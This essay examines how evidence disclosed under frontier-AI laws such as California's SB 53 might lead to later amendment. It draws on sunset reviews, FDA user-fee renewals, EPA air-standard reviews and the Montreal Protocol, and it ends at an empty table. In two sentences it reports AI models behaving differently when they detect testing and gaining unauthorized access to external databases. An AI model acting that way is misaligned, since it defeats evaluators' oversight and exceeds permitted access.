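# How evidence disclosed under AI laws is meant to lead to later regulation

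## What it takes for disclosed evidence to change a law

A disclosure law mainly requires companies to publish or report information, and sets few or no safety standards of its own. Several governments have chosen this form for the most capable AI models. California passed the best-known example, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in 2025, and New York and Illinois followed with similar frameworks. Supporters of these laws promise that lawmakers will use the information to write better rules later. Whether lawmakers do so depends partly on provisions in the statute, such as review dates, powers to update definitions, and duties to report to a legislature.

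### Acting early or waiting

The case for disclosure starts from a problem that Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call the "evidence dilemma". Their report, which governments commissioned after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, synthesizes AI safety research. AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. Governments that act early may entrench measures that fail or do harm, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave people exposed to serious damage. The first edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), warned that if governments wait, mitigation might no longer be possible after a sudden leap in capabilities.

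Bengio and colleagues give several reasons why the evidence lags. Tests before release do not reliably predict how a system will behave in use. Models increasingly distinguish tests from real deployment, so a dangerous capability can escape notice. Developers have incentives to withhold important information. Researchers have robust data on harms from AI-generated media, but they rely on laboratory studies, modeling exercises and theory for risks that may come with future capabilities. A synthesis of this kind also becomes outdated quickly. Their 2026 edition covers work published before December 2025. By the following November, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) described models that had exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorized access to external databases.

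The dilemma is sharpest if legislators can only wait for evidence. They can try to get it sooner by passing a light measure now that makes companies disclose what they know, and leaving more burdensome decisions for later. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) reason this way in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Governor Gavin Newsom requested in September 2024, the month he vetoed an earlier safety bill, SB 1047. Because there are gaps in the evidence, they argue for public transparency, access for outside researchers, and a system for reporting harms after release. In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025) argue more generally that policy should help generate scientific evidence as well as draw on it. SB 53 follows the same "trust but verify" idea, under which companies design their own safety practices and disclose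 the evidence for them, and public bodies check the claims.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) warn in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that a high standard of proof can become a reason never to act. They cite tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, where industries under threat of regulation kept calling for more research. S. J. Green, who ran research at British American Tobacco and later broke with the company, called a demand for scientific proof "a formula for inaction and delay". Casper et al. distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a nutrition label is process. They argue that thin evidence can justify postponing a substantive rule but is a reason to pass a process rule at once, because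 the process rule produces the missing evidence. They list 15 process measures, including model registration, risk assessments and incident reporting. Of the seven jurisdictions they compared in February 2025, only the EU had fully enacted incident reporting.

The cost of these measures varies. A company wrongly covered by a registration rule only has to fill in some forms. An outside risk assessment costs much more, though Casper and colleagues point out that large developers have already promised several of the more demanding steps. The two camps are also closer on this point than the rhetoric suggests. In a 2024 article, a group that overlaps with the California writers asked for a high evidentiary standard where policy is "highly committal", which hardly describes a reporting duty. The main disagreement is over how much evidence should be enough for the step after disclosure.

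Companies also worry that the information they disclose will lead to liability and stricter rules. Casper and his co-authors reply that this could happen only if the information persuaded policymakers to go further, which is no objection in a democracy. This seems a good answer to the companies. But the need to persuade policymakers should trouble anyone who supports disclosure as a first step, because a reporting duty alone does not make policymakers read the reports.

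### The revision loop

The revision loop is the process by which collected evidence reaches a body that can change the rule, which then may or may not change it. Suppose a state requires AI developers to report serious incidents to a safety office. Six things have to happen before those reports change the law, and each can fail. The examples of failure below come from *Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (McCray, Oye and Petersen, 2010), which reports a search of US federal regulation for programs that revise their own rules in light of new knowledge.

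1. Collection. Developers file their reports with the safety office. People file when they have a reason to, and often they have little. Under the older US system for drug side effects, a busy doctor had to infer from narrow evidence that a drug was doing harm, doubt the prescription, and then take the trouble to write to the regulator.
2. Analysis. Staff or outside experts work out what the reports imply for the rule, and somebody has to pay them each time. A panel of American scientists used to update the recommended intake of nutrients about every five years. Its core funding ended in 1995, and since then it has had to assemble sponsors one review at a time.
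3. Report. The analysts put their findings in front of someone who could use them. The US highway safety agency, NHTSA, published a series of studies on the effects of its past rules, but when McCray and his co-authors interviewed its staff, they knew of no use of the studies to adjust a rule.
4. A body with power to change the rule. This is the legislature, or an agency to which the legislature has lent part of its power. Writing the report and holding the power are often separate jobs, so the findings have to cross from one institution to another.
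5. A duty to respond. The body that receives the report must act on it or give reasons for not acting. US agencies have carried a version of this duty since the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which forbids them to turn away a request to amend a rule without explaining why. Such duties can fade. In 2002 the White House budget office reported that the public had named 71 rules in need of change, and the agencies responsible next had to defend 23 of them in writing. By 2004 the office had evidently abandoned the exercise.
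6. Amendment. The rule changes. In 1992 President George H. W. Bush gave every agency 90 days to weed out burdensome regulations. The economist Murray Weidenbaum, a senior adviser on regulatory reform, later wrote that it was "difficult to pinpoint specific changes that resulted".

McCray and colleagues reserve the term "planned adaptation" for programs that commit in advance to re-evaluating a policy from scratch and make a systematic effort to gather new facts for that re-evaluation. They began with 32 reported initiatives and kept five. They dropped over half early because they could not confirm that the program had ever run, or because it touched only minor requirements. Six of these were promises to review rules every two, three or five years. Others did not meet the definition. Some were cases of "changing without learning", where an agency altered rules with no concerted attempt to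 find out how they had worked, and some were cases of "learning without changing", as at NHTSA. The search was informal, covered mainly health, safety and environmental rules, and is now more than fifteen years old, so the exact ratio means little. The more useful finding is that they found no sign that many of the announced reviews had taken place.

*Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2016), the report of a London conference held by the International Risk Governance Council (IRGC), defines planned adaptive regulation in almost the same two parts and explains more fully why it is rare. Kenneth Oye, a political scientist at MIT, told the conference that established firms prefer the rules they grew up under and fear that any revision will only tighten them. Regulators do not want to look arbitrary or to reopen standards they fought over for years. The public has limited interest in regulatory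 improvement, so officials often need a visible event before they can propose a change.

These habits explain why the five surviving programs came from pressure outside the agency, often from Congress. Planned reviews also affect the evidence. McCray and his co-authors argue that if everyone regards a rule as permanent, nobody has much reason to pay for research on whether it works. With a known review date, researchers and funders know when their results will matter. So a disclosure law with no process for revising it may collect poorer evidence as well as make less use of it.

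### The legal devices

Legislators have five main devices for building the loop into a statute. The examples in the table are invented.

| Device | What it does | Example | Who can change the rule | If nobody acts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Review clause | Orders an authority to reassess the law by a set date or at set intervals | "By 1 January 2030, and every three years after that, the ministry shall assess this Act." | The legislature | The rule stays as it is |
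| Delegated power | Lets an executive body amend specified parts of the law | "The agency may by regulation raise or lower the compute threshold in section 4." | The agency, within the limits of the power | The rule stays as it is |
| Agency report | Obliges an agency to send findings or recommendations to the legislature | "Each January the safety office shall send the legislature a summary of reported incidents." | The legislature | The rule stays as it is |
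| Sunset clause | Ends the law or agency on a set date unless the legislature renews it | "This Act expires on 31 December 2031 unless renewed." | The legislature, which can renew, rewrite or let go | The rule disappears |
| Trigger clause | Starts, stops or changes a duty when a stated condition comes true, without a new vote | "After ten serious incidents in one year, every developer must commission an outside audit." | The legislature, in advance; in practice also whoever certifies the condition | The rule changes on its own, unless an official must first certify the condition |

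The last column matters most when a legislature is busy or divided. With a review clause or an agency report, the existing rule stays in place if the recipient ignores the document. A sunset clause forces a decision because the rule expires unless lawmakers renew it. That decision may have little to do with evidence, since the expiry date arrives whether or not anyone has studied the rule. IRGC notes that the push to do research is often the weaker part of adaptive systems.

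Statutes can combine devices. The EU's AI Act, for example, has an article on evaluation and review and also lets the European Commission amend parts of the law by delegated act, a measure that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. The scope of a delegated power can matter as much as its existence. A compute threshold is the amount of training computation, counted in operations (FLOP), above which a model falls under a law. An agency that can change only that number cannot switch to another metric if it decides computation is the wrong one. Bommasani and colleagues recommend in the California report that policymakers provide for changing both the value of a threshold and the metric behind it.

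A law can specify the evidence that will change it or leave the standard open. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) gives the example of the AI Act's list of high-risk systems, where it is unclear what information the EU would need before adding or removing a system. The paper still leans toward open-ended standards, because they let regulators respond to developments that no drafter foresaw. However, such standards make it hard for outsiders to show that a regulator ignored the evidence, since nobody has said what evidence would count. A trigger clause specifies the evidence, but it ties the law to a guess, made years earlier, about which number would matter. In the invented example above, a developer could delay the audit by reporting fewer incidents.

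### Five questions

The same questions apply to an air-quality standard of the 1970s and to an AI law of 2026:

1. Did the authority finish its review on time?
2. Did the review use the evidence that the law had collected?
3. Could the reviewer change the rule?
4. Did anyone have to respond to the findings?
5. Did the rule change, and does a trail lead from the change back to that evidence?

It is easy to check whether a review happened on time, but even a review that meets its deadline can come too late for the technology it covers. Bengio and colleagues report that the coding tasks AI agents could reliably complete grew in one year from those that take a programmer under ten minutes to those that take about half an hour. A review held every three years would cover models that few people still used.

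How reviewers use disclosed evidence depends on what they think the review is for. Bennear and Wiener (2021), in *Institutional Roles and Goals for Retrospective Regulatory Analysis*, separate three goals of a review: checking that a rule is still relevant, improving the rule, and learning about regulation in general. Every US president since the 1970s has called for such reviews, but progress has been slow, which they attribute partly to a mismatch between these goals and the institutions in charge. Incident reports might help a review that aims to improve a reporting rule but be nearly useless to one that aims to cut compliance costs.

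It is hardest to establish that evidence led to an amendment, because rules change for many reasons. At an IRGC conference in January 2016, John Graham of Indiana University gave the example of US fuel-economy standards. In 2012 the federal government set targets for cars through 2025, partly to protect drivers from rising fuel prices, and planned a mid-term review for 2017. By the time of the conference, oil was much cheaper than the government had expected, and the program's cost-benefit case was in doubt. The review gave officials an occasion to revise the targets, but the pressure to do so came from the oil market. Accidents, lobbying and changes of government can have the same effect. An amendment made a few months after a batch of incident reports may therefore have nothing to do with them. A citation in the amending law, or in the documents that lawmakers publish with it, is better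 evidence of a link, though lawmakers can also cite data to support a decision they have already made.

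## Expiry dates and renewal deadlines, from 1976

Supporters of sunset clauses think the threat of expiry makes people learn. Those who want to keep a rule have to show that it works, so they gather evidence before the deadline. Opponents get a regular chance to dispute that evidence, and legislators who would never have reopened an old statute have to vote on it. American states began testing this theory on their own agencies in the 1970s, and since 1992 Congress has put a five-year limit on part of its drug law.

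### The state sunset laws

Colorado passed the first modern sunset law in 1976. Members of the citizens' group Common Cause drafted it when reformers were complaining that licensing boards and regulatory commissions multiplied and never closed. Colorado's regulatory department also claims credit for the term "sunset", according to LegiSource's *Sunset Review*. Daniels's *Termination, Innovation and the American States* (1994) counts three more states adopting sunset laws in 1976, 19 in 1977 and 36 in all by 1981. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Sunset Proposals* records over 70 sunset bills introduced in Congress in 1975 and 1976, but Congress never passed a general sunset law.

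*Sunset Legislation in the States* (Baugus and Bose, 2015) describes the usual review process. The statute gives each agency an end date, typically four to twelve years away. Before that date, auditors or legislative staff interview board members, employees and licensees, attend meetings, and examine minutes, financial audits, complaint records and licensing data. They then recommend that the legislature renew the agency unchanged, renew it with changes, merge it with another, or let it lapse. Committees consider the recommendation, and the agency closes unless a renewal bill passes. About ten states reviewed every agency this way, while the others reviewed only regulators or a chosen list of agencies.

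In 1981 Common Cause sent a questionnaire to the officials in charge of the reviews, and every state with a sunset law replied. *The Status of Sunset in the States* (Stephens, 1982) reports that the states had reviewed nearly 1,500 agencies in six years. Legislatures had ended almost one in five, modified one in three, and renewed most of the rest with little or no change. The report's favorable conclusion should be given less weight because Common Cause had campaigned for sunset laws and the officials were judging their own work.

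The problems the same officials admitted are more credible. Almost half the states said they lacked good information on how agencies performed, which reviews are supposed to examine. Half complained that reviews took too much time, and the median review took 500 staff hours. A third heard only from the licensed professions. Pressure from professional associations was the main reason legislators voted against the evaluators' recommendations.

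Many states then gave up sunset review. Daniels cites the political scientist Richard Kearney, who found in 1990 that twelve of the 36 had repealed or suspended their laws. The Center for Effective Government's *Sunset Commissions* (2006) reports that the figure had reached 16 by 2001, out of 32 states that said in a survey they had tried sunset review. Baugus and Bose, who define sunset laws more loosely, list only five repeals up to 2010, so the number depends on what one counts.

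The most likely reason some states dropped out is that the reviews were too much work for the legislatures that most wanted them. An early study by Keith Hamm and Roby Robertson found that sunset laws appealed to legislatures with few professional resources and a large bureaucracy to supervise. Kearney found that the states that dropped out, except Illinois, also had few professional resources. Their part-time legislators had little staff and could not get through the evaluations. Some of the states that dropped out had closed many agencies, including 50 in Illinois and 28 in Arkansas. South Carolina ended its program in 1998 after finding that the reviews cost far more than they brought in.

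One state listed in the *Summary of Sunset Legislation* in The Book of the States kept some form of review but ended automatic expiry. Its agencies used to expire every six years. Since 1992, an agency there has continued unless the legislature passes a bill to close it.

### The Texas commission

Texas passed its sunset law in 1977 and still applies it. The Texas Sunset Advisory Commission has twelve members: five senators, five representatives and two members of the public. It has a permanent staff, which most of the states that dropped sunset review lacked. An agency under review first writes a report on itself. The staff then investigate for months and publish recommendations, the commission takes public testimony and votes, and a bill goes to the legislature. If the legislature renews an agency, it is usually for 12 years. An abolished agency has up to a year to wind up its business.

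Besides cost, the statute requires reviewers to ask whether an agency's functions could be less burdensome and still protect the public, and whether the reports it must file by law serve a useful purpose. Few legislatures have a schedule for checking whether the reports they require are useful.

*Sunset in Texas* (2025), by the Texas Sunset Advisory Commission, reports that the state has carried out 603 reviews since 1977, abolished 42 agencies and programs, and consolidated 54. About 7 percent of reviews therefore ended in abolition and 9 percent in a merger, while most of the effect came through amendments. Since 2001 the legislature has enacted 80 percent of the commission's recommendations for changes in statute. For example, a review in 2018 and 2019 found that Texas still regulated alcohol under laws largely unchanged since 1935, and the legislature cut the number of licenses and permits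 from 75 to 36. The commission also claims $1.1 billion in savings and revenue since 1985, or $17 for each dollar spent on it. The commission is reporting on its own value here, and the 80 percent figure shows that legislators followed its advice but doesn't measure whether the changes worked.

In 2025 the legislature let the Texas Lottery Commission expire by declining to pass a renewal bill. It moved the lottery to the state licensing department and gave the lottery a new end date in 2029. Reviewers had found that the commission's members often played a passive role and had no clear plan for the agency. Legislators were also under pressure from a scandal over a group that had bought nearly every possible ticket to win a $95 million jackpot in 2023.

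### Studies of whether sunset review works

Baugus and Bose collected the results of 505 reviews in eleven states, mostly from 2005 to 2014. Legislatures ended 104 of the boards or laws, or 21 percent. But Ohio accounted for more than half of the reviews and 79 of the terminations, because it reviews many small boards and ad hoc committees. Without Ohio, the share is about 11 percent. The sample is also uneven, with 79 reviews from Texas and one from Hawaii, and it covers only states that published their results. In a smaller set of 15 reviews, which Baugus and Bose call nonscientific, five boards or laws survived without significant change and seven survived with significant changes.

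Baugus and Bose also looked for savings and found conflicting evidence. A Nevada study estimated that Texas had saved $27 for each dollar it spent on reviews. Jonathan Waller's 2009 dissertation found that states with sunset laws spent slightly less per person, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Both findings could be true if inefficient states were more likely to adopt the laws and then caught up with the others, but nobody has shown that this happened.

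Quandt and Jones (2026) make a much larger claim in *An Iridescent Sunset*, which compares states that adopted sunset laws with similar states that did not, from 1963 to 2022. Quandt summarizes the results for the Archbridge Institute in *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*. Adoption went with a rise in output per person of about 27 percent within ten years. That is far too much to credit to reviews of licensing boards. Alaska, Louisiana, Oklahoma and Texas all adopted their laws in 1976 or 1977, shortly before oil prices soared, which may explain part of the result. Quandt also reports that the average effect shrinks when he leaves out states without a good match, and that some groups of adopters show losses. His finding that gains fade after about five years is easier to believe, since the first reviews would clear out the weakest agencies and the survivors would learn how to pass.

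*Analyzing the Effectiveness of State Regulatory Review* compares rules for regulatory review across all fifty states and finds that sunset provisions do most to reduce the amount of regulation. A smaller rulebook may be better, or it may have lost useful rules. Together, these studies measure terminations, spending, output and the volume of rules, but none measures whether legislators used what they learned from a review to write a better law.

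Baugus and Bose offer an explanation of why states keep the process although it closes few agencies. Most state legislators work part time, and an agency drifts toward the governor's preferences while they are away. Legislators can credibly threaten to let a single board expire, but not to cut a whole department's budget to discipline that board. Baugus and Bose quote a Texas senator, Carl Parker: "with the specter of sunset even the lowliest legislator can have an impact." On this account, a deadline helps legislators get useful answers from agencies, but how they use those answers depends on what they wanted from the agency.

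### The argument for temporary laws, and against it

The law professor Jacob Gersen makes the fullest case that expiry helps legislators use evidence. *Temporary Legislation* (Gersen 2007) starts from the fact that temporary and permanent laws differ only in what happens if nobody acts, since Congress can repeal a permanent law at any time and renew a temporary one indefinitely. But passing any bill through two chambers takes a great deal of time and bargaining, so the default often stays in place. A permanent law therefore tends to reflect what legislators knew when they passed it. With a temporary law, they have to spend time and bargain again at each renewal, but each time they can use information that did not exist before.

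If a legislature regulates a new technology for five years, it must then vote on renewal, knowing by that time which accidents happened, what compliance cost and which predictions failed. Gersen thinks this makes temporary laws especially suitable for newly recognized risks, which legislators address while alarmed and with little information. His main case is the legislation passed after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Utah has since put an expiry date on its AI law.

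The idea is much older than the sunset movement. The US Constitution limits army appropriations to two years, and Alexander Hamilton defended the limit because it would force Congress to debate the need for an army repeatedly and in public. Gersen finds Hamilton's reasoning plausible but unproven. Legislators may find a temporary law easier to pass and then examine it less closely at renewal. Earlier research cited in *An Experimental Test of Sunset Clauses* (Underhill and Ayres, 2022) suggests that bills with sunset provisions are indeed more likely to pass.

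If renewal becomes routine, the extra information goes unused. Idaho's administrative rules expire every year, and an assessment quoted by the Idaho Freedom Foundation found them "more or less automatically extended". Kysar (2011) rejects the claim that sunsets tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* models renewal as depending on whether certain key legislators could accept the permanent policy that would return if the temporary one lapsed. In this model, they will renew a temporary policy that has performed badly if they find the old one intolerable, and let a successful one lapse if they prefer the old one. This is a serious problem for Gersen's argument, because a legislature can hold a real vote on schedule and still have no use for the evidence.

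With a deadline, lobbyists also know when to turn up. James Madison made a version of this point in 1790 in reply to Thomas Jefferson's proposal that every law expire after 19 years. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, which wants smaller government, complains that interest groups use the state's must-pass renewal bills to enlarge agencies. Baugus and Bose expected to find that legislators used the threat of termination to extract favors from regulated professions. They found weak evidence of this in many states, though they did not measure donations or lobbying directly.

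Companies find it hard to plan around a rule that may expire. Congress let a tax credit for wind power lapse at the end of 1999, 2001 and 2003, and each time new installations in the United States fell sharply the following year. Energy regulation more widely could now face the same problem, because an executive order of April 2025 told agencies to add end dates to many energy rules. According to Jones Day's *Trump Administration's Regulatory Sunset Executive Order Finds Similarities in Longstanding Texas Act* (2025), agencies may extend a rule any number of times, by up to five years each time, after public comment on its costs and benefits.

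An expiry date also means that inaction favors a safety rule's opponents. A company that dislikes the rule only has to block one renewal bill, rather than get a permanent rule repealed. The lapse of a disclosure law would do extra damage by ending the reports that a later legislature would need as evidence.

### The drug user-fee law

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether medicines may go on sale in the United States, had too few reviewers in the 1980s, and companies often waited more than two years for a decision. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies pay fees that the FDA spends on reviewing drugs, and in return the FDA commits to deadlines for most of its decisions. Congress limited this arrangement to five years and has renewed it six times, in 1997, 2002, 2007, 2012, 2017 and 2022. The present term ends in September 2027. Before each expiry,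 the FDA negotiates new goals with the industry and sends them to Congress.

If Congress missed the renewal deadline, the agency would lose the money that pays much of its drug-review staff. Neither party wants that, so renewal is close to certain whatever the law's record. What else the bill will include is uncertain each time, and members of Congress who want to change other parts of drug law try to add their changes to it.

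Under the fee law, the FDA reports to Congress each year on how many decisions it made on time and how it spent the fees. These reports showed that the agency was getting faster. They were not designed to track what happened to patients once a drug was on the market, and the FDA could not spend fee money on tracking this until 2002. That year's renewal allowed some spending on safety monitoring, but only for a drug's first two or three years on sale.

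Merck began selling the painkiller Vioxx in 1999. A trial published in 2000 found more heart attacks among patients on Vioxx than among those on an older painkiller. The FDA could not simply order a new warning, so it negotiated the wording with Merck, and the label changed only in April 2002. In September 2004 Merck withdrew the drug, after another of its trials found extra heart attacks and strokes in patients who had taken it for more than 18 months. About 20 million Americans had used it. The FDA also collected reports of side effects from doctors and companies, but such reports are a poor way to detect this kind of harm, because heart attacks are common among older people with arthritis and a doctor who sees one has little reason to blame a painkiller.

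The Senate held hearings within two months. The FDA asked the Institute of Medicine, part of the National Academies, to examine the drug safety system, and in September 2006 the institute recommended that Congress strengthen the agency's powers over drugs already on sale. By then, senators had introduced bills to do so in 2005 and 2006, but neither had passed. The user fees were due to expire on September 30, 2007, and three days before that, President George W. Bush signed the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act. It renewed the fees and gave the FDA power to order safety changes to labels, require new studies of approved drugs, and impose plans for managing a drug's risks. It also required the agency to build a system that could, by 2012, search the health records of 100 million patients for signs of harm.

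The Vioxx scandal explains most of the safety provisions, and the deadline probably explains why they passed in 2007. The renewals of 1997 and 2002 also had deadlines but no comparable scandal, and neither gave the FDA these powers. From late 2004 to 2006, Congress had the scandal, hearings and bills, but no expiring law to attach the bills to, and it passed none of them. This comparison rests on a handful of cases, and other things also changed in 2007. Democrats took control of Congress in January, and in May a published analysis linked the diabetes drug Avandia to heart attacks. A scandal can also be enough without a deadline. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects abroad, Congress required companies to prove that their drugs worked, although no law was about to expire.

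The 2007 act follows several of the Institute of Medicine's recommendations, so one can trace a path from evidence to amendment here. But the decisive evidence came from Merck's trials and from outside experts. The annual reports under the fee law measured speed, so they could not have shown Congress the problem with Vioxx.

In June 2022 the House passed a renewal bill with many policy changes, including tighter rules for drugs that the FDA approves early on limited evidence. The two chambers could not agree in time, so on September 30, the last day, Congress renewed the fees without most of the changes. It passed several of them that December in a government spending bill.

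## Scheduled scientific review of air quality and ozone rules, from 1977

A sunset date makes legislators vote, but it doesn't require them to learn anything first. For air pollution, Congress chose a different arrangement in 1977: it left the limits in force with no end date, ordered a scientific review of them every five years, and required one official to decide each time whether to change them. In 1987, the countries that signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, agreed to a similar timetable. Both systems have run long enough to compare what the scientists advised with what the rule-makers did.

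### The five-year review of American air standards

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets National Ambient Air Quality Standards, which limit how much of six common pollutants the outdoor air may contain. States must cut emissions until their air meets the limits. The health-based standards must protect the public with a margin of safety. The Supreme Court confirmed in 2001 that EPA may not consider the cost of compliance when it sets them, so by law a review concerns evidence of harm.

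According to McCray and colleagues, Congress added the review duty as a last-minute detail while reconciling the House and Senate versions of the 1977 Clean Air Act amendments. The U.S. Code (2011) requires the EPA administrator to complete "a thorough review" of the standards by December 31, 1980, and every five years after that, and to make such revisions "as may be appropriate".

*Periodic Review of Agency Regulation* (Bennear and Wiener, 2021) describes the steps EPA follows to meet this requirement. Staff first publish a plan with the review's questions and schedule. They then write a science assessment of the research published since the last review, and usually estimate how much harm people would still suffer under the existing limit and under possible alternatives. Staff use these findings to set out options in a policy assessment. The administrator proposes a decision, takes public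 comments, and issues a final rule that keeps or changes the standard.

At each stage the staff must show their drafts to the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee, which Congress created in the same 1977 amendments. It has seven members, including a physician and a member of the National Academy of Sciences, and it normally calls in a larger panel of specialists for each pollutant. The committee also gives the administrator a recommendation. The administrator may reject it, but the Clean Air Act then requires EPA to explain why when it proposes the rule, a duty few review clauses impose.

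The Act also lets any person sue the administrator for missing a legal deadline, and a federal court can then set a timetable. Health and environmental groups, especially the American Lung Association, have used this right repeatedly. McCray and his co-authors found that EPA began several of its reviews only after such suits led to court orders.

### Deadlines and decisions

The table counts five years from each decision, with the first reviews due at the end of 1980. EPA's *Timeline of Particulate Matter (PM) National Ambient Air Quality Standards (NAAQS)* and *Timeline of Ozone National Ambient Air Quality Standards (NAAQS)* list most of the decisions. Particulate matter is dust, soot and droplets. PM10 covers particles up to 10 micrometres across, and PM2.5 covers those up to 2.5, which travel deepest into the lungs.

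| Pollutant | Review due | Decision | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Particulates | December 1980 | July 1987 | Changed: a PM10 limit in place of one on all suspended particles |
| Particulates | July 1992 | July 1997 | Tightened: first limits on PM2.5 |
| Particulates | July 2002 | September 2006 | Tightened: daily PM2.5 limit from 65 to 35 µg/m³ |
| Particulates | September 2011 | December 2012 | Tightened: annual PM2.5 limit from 15 to 12 µg/m³ |
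| Particulates | December 2017 | December 2020 | No change |
| Particulates | None (reconsideration of the 2020 decision) | February 2024 | Tightened: annual PM2.5 limit from 12 to 9 µg/m³ |
| Ozone | December 1980 | February 1979 | Relaxed: from 0.08 to 0.12 parts per million (ppm) over one hour |
| Ozone | February 1984 | March 1993 | No change |
| Ozone | March 1998 | July 1997 | Tightened: 0.08 ppm over eight hours |
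| Ozone | July 2002 | March 2008 | Tightened: 0.075 ppm |
| Ozone | March 2013 | October 2015 | Tightened: 0.070 ppm |
| Ozone | October 2020 | December 2020 | No change |
| Ozone | December 2025 | None by that date | None |

Leaving out the 2024 reconsideration, EPA completed eleven reviews of these two pollutants and changed the standard in eight of them. By this count, it met the deadline twice, and the longest delay was nine years. EPA's own count is slightly more favorable. It announced the December 2020 ozone decision as the second time in the Act's history that it had met the five-year deadline (EPA 2020). This is correct if deadlines fall every five years from the end of 1980, but the previous decision was in October 2015, more than five years earlier. The next ozone review was bound to be late, because EPA published the first volume of its plan only a year before the review was due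 (EPA 2024).

A court can order EPA to make an overdue decision, but not to reach a particular result. The ozone review due in 1984 was still unfinished in 1991, when the American Lung Association sued. EPA's *History of Ground-level Ozone Standards* attributes the suit to new research that had found harm at levels the standard allowed. In 1993 EPA announced that it would leave the standard unchanged. It finished the next review in a little over four years and tightened the standard.

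The particulate standards of 1997 are the clearest case of a scheduled review leading to a new rule based on new evidence. In December 1993, a team led by Harvard researchers published a study that had followed about 8,000 adults in six American cities for 14 to 16 years. After adjusting for smoking and other differences, the team found that the death rate was 26 percent higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted, and that deaths were most closely associated with fine particles. EPA's standard at the time covered PM10 and had no separate limit for the fine particles that seemed to do the most harm. Its review of the particulate standards was already more than a year overdue when the study appeared. The Lung Association sued, a federal court in Arizona set a timetable in 1994, and in 1997 EPA introduced separate limits on fine particles (PM2.5).

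Industry groups objected that they could not check the raw data, which the researchers had promised to keep confidential. The Health Effects Institute, which EPA and vehicle manufacturers fund jointly, arranged for an independent team to reanalyze the data, and in 2000 the team reported much the same results. Meanwhile, Congress gave EPA much more money for particulate research than it had requested, and a committee of the National Academies helped plan ten years of research to inform the coming reviews. McCray and colleagues regard this as the fullest example they found of a program that produces new knowledge as well as responding to it. They ask whether EPA would have moved from smoke to PM10 to PM2.5 as readily without the mandatory reviews. That can't be tested, but the link between the study, the court's timetable and the new limit is unusually direct.

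### When the administrator disagrees with the scientists

The advisory committee worked quietly for almost thirty years, until 2006, when it advised an annual PM2.5 limit of 13 or 14 µg/m³ and the administrator kept the existing 15. The committee protested in writing. In 2008 it advised an ozone limit between 0.060 and 0.070 ppm, and the administrator chose 0.075. The Congressional Research Service's *Air Quality Standards and Sound Science* (2008) describes the committee as sharply critical of several EPA decisions in these years.

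The federal appeals court in Washington treated the two disputes differently. In 2009 it ruled that EPA had not adequately explained why an annual limit of 15 was enough to protect health. It sent the standard back to the agency, which lowered it to 12 in December 2012. In 2013 the court let the health-based ozone limit stand, partly because the committee had not made clear how much of its advice was science and how much was a judgment about acceptable risk. A duty to give reasons can therefore force an agency to reconsider, but an administrator who gives a plausible explanation can still reject the scientists' advice.

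A scheduled review can also become a reason for delay. Early in the Obama administration, EPA decided not to wait for the next ozone review and proposed lowering the 2008 limit to between 0.060 and 0.070 ppm. In September 2011 President Obama told the agency to withdraw the proposal. He said the standard would be reconsidered in 2013 anyway, and states should not have to start applying a limit that might soon change. EPA issued a new limit in October 2015, on the deadline a court had set.

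The most recent particulate decisions had more to do with elections. In October 2018 EPA, under President Trump, disbanded the specialist panel for particulates. The seven remaining members of the advisory committee told the agency that they needed more expertise, then split over whether to tighten the annual limit. EPA kept it at 12 in December 2020. The Biden administration dismissed the whole committee the next spring. In June 2021, according to DieselNet's *US EPA finalizes stronger air quality standards for particulate matter* (2024), it announced that it would reconsider the decision. Most members of the new committee favored a limit between 8 and 10, and EPA chose 9.

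EPA added a supplement on newer studies, but both administrations relied on essentially the same science assessment, finished in December 2019, and came to opposite conclusions. The second Trump administration dismissed the committee again in January 2025. Opponents of a rule can use a review duty too. In November 2025 the administration asked the appeals court to strike down the limit of 9, arguing that its predecessor had skipped the "thorough review" that the Act requires.

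### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. They drift into the upper atmosphere, where sunlight releases their chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields the ground from ultraviolet light. In September 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to halve their use of the five main CFCs by the end of the century. Many of them thought the evidence was incomplete, and some thought the cut was too small, so they also agreed on a way to revisit the figure.

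Article 6 of the protocol requires the parties to assess its controls at least every four years, starting in 1990, using expert panels that they convene beforehand. One panel covers atmospheric science, another the effects of ozone loss on health and the environment, and a third the available technology and its cost. Engineers from companies that make or use the chemicals serve alongside academics and officials on the technology panel and its committees.

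After an assessment, the parties can tighten the rules in two ways. To add a new chemical, they must adopt an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. For a chemical the treaty already covers, they can change the size or timing of the cuts through an "adjustment". A proposed adjustment must reach all parties at least six months before they meet. The parties try to agree by consensus. If they fail, two-thirds of those voting can decide, provided they include a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. The adjustment binds every party six months after the formal notice, including any that voted against it, which few treaties allow.

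The parties used the procedure as soon as they could. In 1989 the panels reported that CFCs and related chemicals were causing the hole that appeared in the ozone layer over Antarctica each spring. They also calculated that even if every country obeyed the protocol, the chlorine in the atmosphere would at least double over the following century. To close the hole, governments would have to eliminate CFCs almost completely, along with two solvents that the treaty did not cover, carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform. In London in June 1990, the parties raised the final CFC cut from 50 to 100 percent. The next assessment, in 1991, reported ozone loss over the middle latitudes of both hemispheres in spring and summer, when people spend more time outdoors. In Copenhagen in November 1992, the parties brought the end date for CFCs forward by four years.

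| Meeting | Cuts in use of the main CFCs by industrialized countries, against 1986 |
| --- | --- |
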